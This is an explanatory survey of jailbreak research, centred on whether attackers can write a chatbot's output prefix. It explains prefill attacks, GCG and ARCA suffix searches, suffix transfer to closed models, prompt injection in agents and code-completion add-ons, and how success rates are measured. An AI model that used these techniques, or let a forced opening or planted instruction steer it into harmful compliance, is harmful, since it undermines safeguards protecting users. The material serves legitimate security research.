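# Whether attackers can control a language model's output prefix

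## How a chatbot's prompt is assembled and its reply generated

A language model's output prefix is the first few words of its reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude largely refuse or comply within those words, so whoever chooses them strongly influences what follows. Security researchers disagree about whether to assume that an attacker can choose them. Some assume that an attacker can write only the user's message. Others note that anyone who runs a model on their own hardware, and the customers of some online services, can also write the start of the reply. Still others argue that models should withstand a forced opening no matter who can force one. The disagreement depends on what text a model receives and who writes each part of it.

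### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Most tokens are longer than a character and shorter than a word, though common words and punctuation marks have their own tokens.

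Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. This loop, called autoregressive generation, continues until the model produces a token that means "stop". A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the software almost always takes the most likely token. Higher values make unlikely tokens more probable. The same question can therefore get different replies on different runs, and an attack that fails once may work on a later try.

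Write x for the prompt and y for the reply, with tokens y₁ to yₙ. The probability of the whole reply is a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same identity as a sum of logarithms. Every factor after the first depends on the prompt and the reply so far.

If someone else supplies the first few tokens of the reply, the model samples only the rest, and the factors for the supplied tokens drop out of the reply's probability. In an invented example, a model opens its reply to some request with a compliant phrase once in 1,000 runs, and after that phrase it answers the request nine times in ten. Without intervention, it answers by this route in 9 runs out of 10,000, but if a caller supplies the phrase, it answers in 9 out of 10.

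### One conversation, as the user sees it and as the model reads it

A chat model receives the conversation as one sequence, although the screen shows separate messages. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the tools to run them, stresses in its guide *Chat templates* that chat models, like all models of this type, "continue a sequence of tokens". A chat template converts the messages into that sequence by wrapping each one in fixed markers that show where it starts and ends and which role it belongs to. Templates differ between models, even between two chat models built from the same base model.

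In this example, the developer of a homework site has told its chatbot to use a friendly tone. A pupil types "What is 2 + 2?" and the screen shows "2 + 2 = 4." The table follows the template that OpenAI (2025) published for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

| Part of the sequence, in order | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| A marker that opens the system message | The provider's template |
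| The model's identity, the date, how much to reason | The provider |
| Markers that close that message and open the developer's | The provider's template |
| The instruction to use a friendly tone | The developer |
| Markers that close that message and open the user's | The provider's template |
| The question | The user |
| Markers that close the question and open the reply | The provider's template |
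| A little reasoning, which OpenAI advises hiding from users, then the answer | The model |
| A marker that ends the reply | The model |

The output prefix begins right after the marker that opens the reply. Developers have ordinary reasons to write it themselves. For example, a programmer who wants an answer in JSON, a strict data format, can start the reply with the first characters of a JSON record so that the model doesn't write a chatty introduction first. In Hugging Face's software, a single option makes the template omit the end marker from an unfinished assistant message, and the model continues from where the message stops. With some reasoning models, the caller can write the start of the reasoning instead of the start of the visible answer.

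An opening that a caller supplies in this way is called a prefill. In an example from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide written for a 2024 model, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour, and the developer starts the reply with a sentence that chooses green and stops at "because". Providers now differ on whether they accept prefills. Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro lists Anthropic among those that block them, starting with Claude 4.6.

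### Why a supplied opening passes for the model's own

The formula above depends on the earlier tokens of the reply but not on where they came from. If a caller supplies the same tokens the model would have generated, the next step of the computation is the same. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes everything a model receives, including its own reasoning, as "a single continuous stream of tokens". The template labels authorship only with role markers, and a prefill comes after the marker that labels text as the model's own.

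A model can detect that an opening differs from what it would have written. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, the spread of a model's next-token probabilities, which is low when one token is nearly certain. Entropy was three to four times lower when chat-trained models continued their own text than when they continued text from elsewhere. It rose when a prefill was on a different topic from the one the model was about to choose. Llama-3.1-70B could also report a prefill when prompted for a verdict. In the five topic areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

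In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They kept the questions a model answered consistently, inserted text arguing for the opposite answer, and then asked the model whether it had written that text. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text was placed, and never flagged untouched text. When asked the most probing questions, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. When the researchers prefilled the start of the visible answer, in 28% of cases the model flagged the text as foreign but still followed it.

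Models do worse on harmful content. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) covers ten open-weight models after prefill attacks. None reliably recognised that an attack had produced its reply, and on average the models claimed to have intended the prefilled reply 25.3% of the time. The common claim that a model cannot tell a prefill from its own words is therefore accurate for openings the model might have written, but only roughly true for others. Most of the questioning in these tests also comes after the reply, when an attacker would already have it.

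### Refusal training and jailbreaks

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to trillions of tokens of text, some of it about dangerous subjects. Alignment training then adjusts the model to follow instructions and behave as its developers want. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) describe the two standard methods of the time in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* Instruction tuning trains the model on tasks paired with instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback favours replies that human raters prefer. The part of alignment training called refusal training makes the model likely to refuse harmful requests. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) point out in *Sockpuppetting* that it does not remove the model's knowledge of dangerous subjects. Some researchers hold that it mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they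 call shallow alignment.

A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. A bread recipe can serve as a harmless example of such an answer. An input-only attack changes only the text the user is allowed to send. The attacker might wrap the request in a story or add an adversarial suffix, which is a string, usually found by automated search, that makes the model likely to begin with a compliant target opening, here a promise to give the recipe. A prefill attack writes that promise directly into the reply, without a search. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis explain that both can work because, although a refusal is the most likely continuation of the request alone, once the reply has agreed to the request, the answer is plausibly the most likely continuation.

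The terms in this field are easy to confuse. "Prefix" can mean text placed before the user's prompt, which is still input, or the output prefix, which comes after the prompt has ended. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis study a string that they place at the start of the reply but call a suffix, because a suffix-search method finds it.

Engineers also use "prefill" to mean the first stage of running a model, in which the system processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for each token in a cache. In the second stage, decoding, the system uses that cache to generate the reply token by token. Every request goes through the prefill stage, even if the caller supplied no part of the reply.

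### Threat models and four kinds of access

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, can see and can change. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formally define one for jailbreaks in three parts: a criterion for what counts as a harmful reply, a distribution over the requests an attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack (the attacker's resources, information and constraints). The dispute over the output prefix is about the conditions. Carlini and colleagues assume the attacker can write the user's messages but cannot change the markers or the earlier history. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis assume the attacker can write anywhere in the template but cannot retrain the model. Which assumption is realistic depends on how the attacker reaches the model.

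On a consumer chat website such as ChatGPT, the user types into one box. The provider's software applies the template and puts everything the user types inside the user's message.

A developer API, which programmers use to connect their own products to a model, gives the caller more control over the prompt. The caller typically writes the developer's instructions and sends the conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with a role. The provider's software still applies the template, and the provider decides whether the list may end in a half-written assistant message.

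A company that hosts an open-weight model runs parameters that anyone can download and sells access to the model. The host, which may not be the firm that trained the model, determines what a caller can write. Several hosts offer prefilling, according to Dotsinski and Eustratiadis.

When a person runs a model locally, no provider controls how they use it. Common programs apply the template by default, but the user can edit it, write any token anywhere and retry without limit. The user can also retrain the model or compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output. The conversation is filtered only if the user adds a filter.

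### What an attack success rate counts

Jailbreak papers report their results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a reply that a judge counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a search for phrases from a list of refusals, or another language model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate as the average score over all requests, where a request scores 1 if the judge counts at least one of up to K replies as harmful and 0 otherwise. Each part of this definition varies from paper to paper.

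AdvBench, a widely used set from 2023, contains 520 requests, each paired with a target opening. Many are near-duplicates, so Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 without the repeats. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran most of their experiments on the first 100. ClearHarm, a newer and smaller set, contains only unambiguously harmful requests. Other sets include requests that are less clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one set of 160 requests. The models tested had given supposedly harmful answers to these 31 to 52% of the time without any attack. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke the OpenAI policy it was meant to test.

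The choice of judge can move an attack's measured success rate from near 100% to near zero. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to three small open-weight models. A search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the requests as successful attacks, while a language model that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. Many of the supposed successes only translated the request back into English. No judge was always the stricter one. A trained classifier gave a fiction-based attack a success rate of 0%, while the language-model judge gave it 37.3%. Using the same judge for every system does not solve the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems each give harmful replies half the time, and a judge is right about 80% of each system's replies. Because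 the judge overcounts harmful replies from one system and undercounts them from the other, it reports rates of 60% and 46%.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published comparison on Llama 2, a 2023 model, gave one attack that many replies per request to choose from and a suffix attack only one. The reported success rates were 89% for the first attack and 31% for the suffix attack. They also sent a smaller Llama 2 model unaltered requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests counted as successful without any jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues repeated requests 100 times at an ordinary temperature. Their language-model judge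 flagged a harmful reply for half the requests, compared with none when the model had a single try.

The same objection applies to prefill research. The best results in Dotsinski and Eustratiadis count an attack as successful if any of three prefills works, whereas a standard prefill attack gets one try. A difference in success rates between a prefill attack in one paper and a suffix attack in another is therefore weak evidence of how much controlling the opening of the reply helps an attacker. Studies that run both attacks on the same model and requests, with the same judge and number of tries, provide better evidence.

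## The view that attackers can write only the user's message

The main argument for this view comes from the 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues. They tested whether attacks designed for older language models would also work on chatbots, so they had to decide which parts of the prompt an attacker could change.

They agreed that the opening of the reply matters. They were trying to elicit toxic language, and they counted a reply as toxic if it contained a chosen word. Scoring whole replies during a search would have been slow, so they searched for inputs that made the model begin with a few harmful tokens. Models that began this way went on to produce harmful text. In their setup, though, the attacker could not write those tokens directly and had to get the model to generate them.

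### Fixed text on both sides of the attacker's message

Because the application inserts the role markers, Carlini and colleagues write the model's reply as

Gen(P_pre ‖ X ‖ P_post)

where ‖ joins pieces of text and X is the attacker's message. P_pre is everything before that message, such as the system message, the earlier conversation and the marker that opens the user's turn. P_post is everything after it, including the marker that opens the reply. On the homework site, the pupil can type anything at all as X, but the model always reads P_post last. The researchers expected attackers to face some fixed format of this kind in most applications, not only in chat.

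Carlini and colleagues contrasted their setup with that of an earlier paper by Jones and colleagues, in which the attacker controls either the whole prompt, Gen(X), or only its end, Gen(P_pre ‖ X). In both cases, the output directly follows the attacker's text. On a chat model, Gen(P_pre ‖ X) would describe a prefill if P_pre ended with the marker that opens the reply. Carlini and colleagues considered the earlier setup much easier for the attacker but "not relevant for current chat bot deployments". They called their own setup, which gives the attacker less power, more general because leaving P_post empty gives the earlier one.

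Later work suggests that refusals depend heavily on the last few tokens of the prompt. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that one extra space at the end of the template could get around the refusal training of chat models of that time. Someone typing into a chat website cannot add that space. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the model's internal signs of having recognised harmful content were much clearer at the markers between the user's message and the reply than at the words of the reply. The signs became clearer the further into a harmful reply the researchers inserted the markers again. An experiment that lets the attacker edit the end of the prompt may therefore overstate the risk on a chat website.

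However, an attacker who cannot edit the markers can still affect what the model computes when it reads them. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied suffixes found by a search method called GCG, mostly on a small open-weight model, Gemma2-2B. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones in such models. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the markers, previously successful attacks consistently failed. When they copied the attention results at the markers from a successful attack into a failed one, the failed attack usually succeeded. So the markers may offer little protection even if users cannot write them.

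### How ARCA searches for prompts

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) wrote *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* to help developers find a model's failures before release, not to model an attack on a chatbot. A developer can put any text anywhere in the input, so the limits of a chat website did not apply. The models they tested, GPT-2 and GPT-J, continue text and have no chat template.

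Their algorithm, ARCA (autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent), searches for a prompt x and an output o at the same time. The developer supplies a score φ(x, o) that is high for the behaviour of interest, such as a French prompt producing an English output. The pair must also satisfy f(x) = o, where f(x) is the text the model generates from x when the software always takes the most likely next token. ARCA tries out candidate outputs during the search, but a pair counts only if the model generates o from x alone, with no part of o forced.

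The condition f(x) = o is hard to optimise because it either holds or fails, with no gradient to show which changes would help. ARCA instead maximises

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

where λ sets the weight of the second term and p(o | x) is the probability of the output given the prompt. If that probability is above one half, so is the factor for each token, which makes every token of o the most likely one at its position, and f(x) = o must hold. In practice, the condition often held at much lower probabilities.

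Coordinate ascent means improving one token at a time while the others stay fixed. Trying every token in the vocabulary at one position would take a separate run of the model for each, so ARCA first ranks the candidates with a cheaper estimate. For a candidate v at position i of the output, it splits log p(o | x) into two parts:

- **Exact part:** log p(o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v | x)
- **Linearised part:** log p(oᵢ₊₁, …, oₙ | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v)

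The exact part measures how well v follows the text before it, and one run of the model gives this value for every candidate. The linearised part measures how well v leads to the tokens after it. ARCA estimates this part together with φ by averaging the gradients at 32 randomly chosen tokens and multiplying the average by each candidate's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.

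Earlier methods relied on the gradient alone, which works poorly for output tokens. The gradient measures how a token affects what comes later but not how likely the token itself was, so the gradient of log p(o | x) with respect to the last output token is zero. For prompt tokens, a linear approximation based on the gradient is enough, because the model does not have to generate them.

ARCA then computes the full objective for the 32 highest-ranked candidates, keeps the best one and moves to the next position. It stops when f(x) = o and φ is high enough, or after 50 rounds.

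In one harmless test, Jones and colleagues looked for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the name of a sitting US senator. ARCA succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 58% for an earlier method called AutoPrompt. One prompt it found was "Florida governor", which GPT-2 completed with the name of Rick Scott, a former governor who had become a senator. Toxic targets were harder, and ARCA failed more often than it succeeded when they were three tokens long, although some of them may have been impossible to reach with any prompt.

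### The same attack on a chat prompt

Carlini and colleagues ran ARCA with fixed text after the attacker's tokens. They took harmless conversations from a public dataset, cut each one off after a random number of rounds and added the marker that opens the model's reply. The attacker could change up to 30 tokens, placed before or after the user's question, and succeeded if the model produced a toxic target of one to three tokens. They also tested GBDA, a 2021 attack that adjusts the probabilities of candidate tokens and then picks the most likely ones.

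| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no chat or safety training | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA, described as chat-trained but not aligned | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with alignment training | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

On LLaMA, ARCA's success rate rose from 2% to 61% when its tokens came after the question, closer to the reply. This supports the argument that control near the end of the prompt helps an attacker. On Vicuna, the attack rarely worked in either position.

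The experiment does not show how much the markers hindered the attack, because the researchers did not run a matching test without them. They compared their results with those of Jones and colleagues, where ARCA got toxic text from GPT-2 less than 40% of the time despite controlling every token before the output. ARCA did better on GPT-2 in the chat format, with 67% and 84%, probably because it had 30 tokens to work with, compared with two to eight in the earlier study.

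### Whether the attacks failed or the models resisted

Vicuna's low numbers could mean that its training had made it robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They took short pieces of Wikipedia text, such as one ending in "Barack", which GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama". They then put up to a million different token sequences in front of each piece and recorded what GPT-2 generated next. A few sequences changed the continuation. For example, if the added text contains an opening bracket, the model may close the bracket after "Barack". The researchers chose such rare continuations, with a probability of about one in a million, as targets for the attacks. Brute force had already found an input that produced each target, so any failure was due to the attack.

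ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA 3.1%. When they could change ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Fixed text separated the attacker's tokens from the output, as in a chat prompt. The test used only GPT-2 because brute force on larger models would have taken too much computation, but the researchers reasoned that attacks that fail on an easy model are unlikely to succeed on a harder one. Vicuna's 8% was therefore not evidence that it could withstand a better input-only attack.

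Images gave stronger evidence that such attacks were possible. Some chatbots accept a picture as part of the user's message, and an attacker can adjust pixel values in tiny steps, which makes gradient methods far more effective on images than on words. Carlini and colleagues optimised images to make several open models begin their replies with chosen toxic text, and succeeded every time without writing any of the reply themselves. The researchers conjectured that a better search over text could do the same to text-only models, and GCG did so the following month. The view that attackers can write only the user's message therefore doesn't imply that a chatbot is safe from them.

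### Malicious users and malicious third parties

Carlini and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker. A malicious user types the attack into the chatbot to get a forbidden answer, and has no reason to hide it. A malicious third party attacks someone else's assistant by planting instructions in text that the assistant will read, which is called prompt injection. For example, an honest user might ask an assistant to summarise an email in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to forward the user's other emails. This attacker may need to keep the text inconspicuous.

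Neither attacker writes the opening of the reply. In the email example, the stranger's text is X, and the user's request is part of the fixed text around it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, covers both cases with one attacker, who controls user inputs and outside content but cannot change the system prompt, the model's parameters or the infrastructure.

In their 2023 experiments, however, Carlini and colleagues mainly wanted to measure worst-case behaviour by finding any valid input that made an aligned model misbehave. They write that "for the most part we are not concerned with any particular practical adversary", although they thought their attacks would probably work for both kinds of real attacker.

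This weakens the case for applying their restriction everywhere. If the aim is to learn the worst a model can do, it is not obvious why the attacker should be unable to write the start of the reply. They ruled this out because chatbots of the time did not allow it. That reason concerns how companies deployed models in June 2023, and it does not hold where a caller can write the start of the reply, as Vega and colleagues later objected about open-weight models.

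### Code completion as an exception

Carlini and colleagues made one exception, for tasks such as code completion, where a model continues a file that a programmer is editing. They accepted that an attacker probably can control the text right before the output in these tasks.

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack of this kind. The attacker makes a malicious add-on for a code editor, and the victim is the programmer who uses it. Each time the editor requests a completion, the add-on secretly inserts a short comment on the line above. The researchers found the comment by repeatedly changing random tokens and keeping the versions that produced insecure code most often. They tested 16 types of security flaw in five programming languages on several open models and two commercial services, including GitHub Copilot.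 The attack raised the share of insecure completions by about 50 percentage points, while most of the models still wrote working code nearly as often as before. Developing the attack for one of the commercial models cost less than $10.

In this example, the attacker's comment is very close to where the model's output begins, but the attacker does not necessarily write the last tokens before the output, since the programmer may already have typed part of the current line. The comment also works as an instruction rather than as the beginning of the insecure code, so this is still an attack on the input.

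Programmers can also be the attackers. *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools* (2024) reports how often jailbreaks designed for completion tools worked on those tools and on general models. The most successful jailbreak worked 99.4% of the time on Copilot and 46.3% on Amazon Q, another completion tool. It worked 68.3% of the time on GPT-3.5, 23.8% on GPT-4 and 36.5% on GPT-4o. The products differ in their models and safeguards as well as their prompt formats, so these figures cannot show how much the format contributed.

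### A formal version for adversarial suffixes

A precise limit on the attacker has a practical advantage, because it lets researchers prove that a defence works against every attack within the limit. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, define the suffix threat model as a set of prompts:

SuffixTM(P, l) = { P + α : |α| ≤ l }

P is a harmful request, α is the attacker's suffix, and l is the maximum suffix length in tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and l = 20, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible suffixes, far too many to check one by one.

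Their defence, erase-and-check, avoids that problem. It runs a harm filter on the whole prompt, then removes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each removal. If the filter flags any version, the system treats the prompt as harmful. Suppose the forbidden request is for a bread recipe and the attacker adds 12 tokens of gibberish. After 12 removals, the filter checks the original request. As long as the suffix has at most d tokens, erase-and-check is therefore at least as likely to catch the attacked request as the filter is to catch the plain one. One version of the filter, based on Llama 2, caught 92% of the requests in AdvBench. A smaller model trained for the task caught all 120 held-out test requests. With either filter, the procedure passed at least 97% of harmless prompts.

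The guarantee covers only some of the attacks possible for someone who writes the user's message. A user can reword the whole request, translate it or turn it into a story, and SuffixTM includes none of these. Kumar and colleagues also define versions in which the attacker inserts one block of tokens anywhere in the request, or scatters single tokens through it. Defending against scattered tokens quickly comes to require a lot of computation. Even with the smaller filter, checking one prompt for up to six of them took 28 seconds on average.

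A prefill attack is outside all three definitions because it adds text after the prompt. If it leaves the request unchanged, a filter that recognises the plain request would still catch it, but someone running the model locally need not use a filter.

### The assumption in recent research

Researchers still commonly assume that attackers can write only the user's message. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defence, assumes that the attacker can only submit user input and see the final result. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) gives the attacker similar access and calls this setting "the dominant real-world risk surface" for deployed systems.

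*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a public test from an industry consortium, assumes that the attacker sends a single prompt and has no access to the model's weights or system prompt. The researchers sent 264 harmful requests unaltered, then sent versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Across eight systems, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbreaks. For the three smaller models, the average rise was about 21 percentage points. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests, perhaps because they refused prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, or because of errors in the automated judging.

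All eight systems are open-weight models. Maple and colleagues left out closed models to keep their test prompts private and because some providers' terms may forbid this kind of testing. The results therefore describe what an attacker can do through the user's message alone, on models that anyone can run without being limited to that message.

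## How suffix attacks make the model write the opening itself

Most later suffix attacks build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Like Carlini and colleagues, they assume that the attacker can change only the user's message. GCG leaves the request intact and adds about 20 tokens after it, chosen to make the model itself begin its reply with a target opening that complies with the request.

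### The target opening and its loss

An attacker who wants a forbidden bread recipe could search for a suffix that makes the model produce one particular recipe word for word. Zou and colleagues argue that many other recipes would do, that the model may assign the chosen one a low probability, and that the suffix would be useless for any other request. They therefore target only the start of the reply, an agreement that restates the request, and let the model write the rest.

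For a prompt x and a target opening t of H tokens, the loss is

L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x)

A lower loss means a more likely opening. Suppose the target is the four tokens "Here is the recipe". Without a suffix, the model gives the first token a probability of 0.02. It gives the next three probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each conditional on the tokens before it. The joint probability is 0.0072 and the loss, using natural logarithms, is 4.93. A suffix then raises the four probabilities to 0.6, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, which gives a joint probability of 0.487 and a loss of 0.72. The opening used to appear in fewer than one reply in 100 and now appears in almost half. Most of the gain comes from the first token, which is now 30 times as likely, while the other three together contribute a factor of just over two.

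Targeting only the first token often worked in earlier attacks that used images. With text, the search can find a suffix that makes an agreeable first word likely by changing the request. For example, the suffix might tell the model to forget the recipe and tell a joke instead. Restating the original request in the target opening helps prevent this, because a model about to tell a joke is unlikely to mention the recipe first.

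### How the search picks tokens

Each round of GCG has four steps:

1. Write every suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary token, where the current token has a 1 and all the others have a 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to this list estimates how much each possible replacement would raise or lower the loss.
2. At each of the 20 positions, shortlist the 256 replacements with the most promising gradients. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
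3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each resulting prompt to compute the true loss.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss and start the next round.

Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 rounds. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, testing every swap would take a million runs of the model per round. GCG, like ARCA, therefore uses gradients to narrow the candidates before checking them exactly.

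AutoPrompt, the older method that ARCA also outperformed, works almost the same way as GCG, except that it picks one position first and considers replacements only there. Considering replacements at every position made a large difference. In one test, the searched tokens made up the whole user message, and the attack succeeded only if the model produced a given harmful string exactly. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded for 88 of 100 strings and AutoPrompt for 25. On Llama 2, the figures were 57 and 3.

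The strings averaged 16 tokens, longer than many prefills. An attacker who could write only the user's message, but could use the model's weights to search for a suffix, could therefore often control each token of the reply's opening.

In the more familiar test, the tokens followed a harmful request, and any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success. GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 requests with Vicuna and 56 with Llama 2. These figures depend on how success is judged. When Nguyen and colleagues ran a shorter GCG search on both models, the success rates were 90% for Vicuna and 34% for Llama 2 using a check for refusal phrases, but 34% and 18% using a language model as the judge.

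### Fitting one suffix to many requests and models

A suffix that took hundreds of thousands of model runs to find is more useful if it works on other requests. To find such a suffix, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests, each with its own target opening, and searched for a single suffix that lowered the total. They scaled the gradients before adding them so that no request dominated. They also started with one request and added the next only once the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using all 25 from the start.

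The final suffix worked on 98% of new requests on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2. Suffixes made for one request at a time worked on 56% on Llama 2, so fitting a suffix to many requests may help the search find more effective suffixes as well as save work.

The same sum can include losses from several models. The gradients have one entry per vocabulary token, so they can be added directly only if the models divide text into the same tokens. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) removes this restriction with a random search that uses only the models' token probabilities.

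### Copying suffixes to closed models

The provider of a closed model does not release its weights, so an attacker cannot compute gradients on it. But the attacker can use open models, called surrogates, to find a suffix and then paste it into a prompt for the closed model. Zou and colleagues used versions of Vicuna and Guanaco as surrogates and tried 388 harmful requests on five commercial models of the time.

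| Text sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request plus an instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request plus one suffix found on four surrogates | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Success with at least one of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

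The researchers summarised the success rates as up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude, but in the detailed figures GPT-4 was much more resistant than GPT-3.5. In the last row, the attacker could also make four attempts per request, and PaLM 2 gave eight replies per attempt. Even so, one suffix worked far better on most of these models than asking for the same opening in plain words. Part of one suffix looked like a garbled version of that request, with an instruction to restate the first sentence and start with an agreement.

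GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, so a suffix found on Vicuna was in effect tuned to an imitation of GPT-3.5. A content filter in Claude's chat interface, absent from its API, may have lowered Claude's figures. Searching for longer did not reliably help, because success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell as the suffix became too specific to the surrogate models.

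In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested suffixes on 13 open models and found that copying them from one model to another worked less reliably than the 2023 results suggested. Models trained on preferences between replies were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with suffixes found by searching on those same models. Models trained only on example conversations were highly vulnerable, although they refused harmful requests without a suffix.

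Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four small open models to find out why some suffixes transfer (*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*). They measured each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average internal state after harmful prompts and after harmless ones. Suffixes that pushed the state strongly away from this direction were the most likely to work on other requests. Requests that activated the direction only weakly were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between requests had little effect on transfer, and some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

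### Results on models from 2025 and 2026

Copied GCG suffixes have done poorly on newer closed models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) gave each attack 15 tries per request, with the models' reasoning turned off. GCG suffixes succeeded on 99% of requests on GPT-3.5, 15% on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Sending the plain request 15 times succeeded on 56%, 7% and 5% respectively, so on Claude Sonnet 4 the suffixes worked slightly less often than the plain request. Three GCG successors scored between 2% and 5% on that model. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which introduces another successor, reports 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models, all older than Claude Sonnet 4.

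Despite these failures, attacks through the user's message can still work. One attack in the same comparison, which puts a suffix found by search inside a long hand-written prompt, had a 44% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4. The best attack that disguised the request reached 60% on that model and 98% on GPT-4o, though Luo and Han allowed it 36 tries.

Suffixes also transfer poorly in prompt injection. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) planted instructions in emails, files and other material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for its user. They used GCG to search for tokens, placed before and after the instruction, that would make the agent begin its response by agreeing to carry it out. Targeting this agreement worked better than targeting the exact text of the command the agent would have to issue.

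Hofer and colleagues searched for suffixes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and kept cases where the attack worked on that model. Suffixes fitted to many tasks at once then succeeded 36.0% of the time on Qwen3-32B and 29.6% on an even larger Qwen model. The rate was 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The suffixes seem to depend on features that a family of models shares.

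An attacker who has the weights can run GCG directly on the model instead of copying a suffix, but results on recent models vary widely. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) got harmful replies from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 4.0% of AdvBench requests and 12.3% of harmful coding requests. On two much smaller models, the AdvBench rates were 62.6% and 39.9%. They suggest that effective suffixes are harder to find for large models, but they tested only 100 swaps in each of 200 rounds, less than a tenth of the number tested in the original GCG attack. On Qwen3-8B, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 74% when they checked replies for refusal phrases and 28% when a language model judged them.

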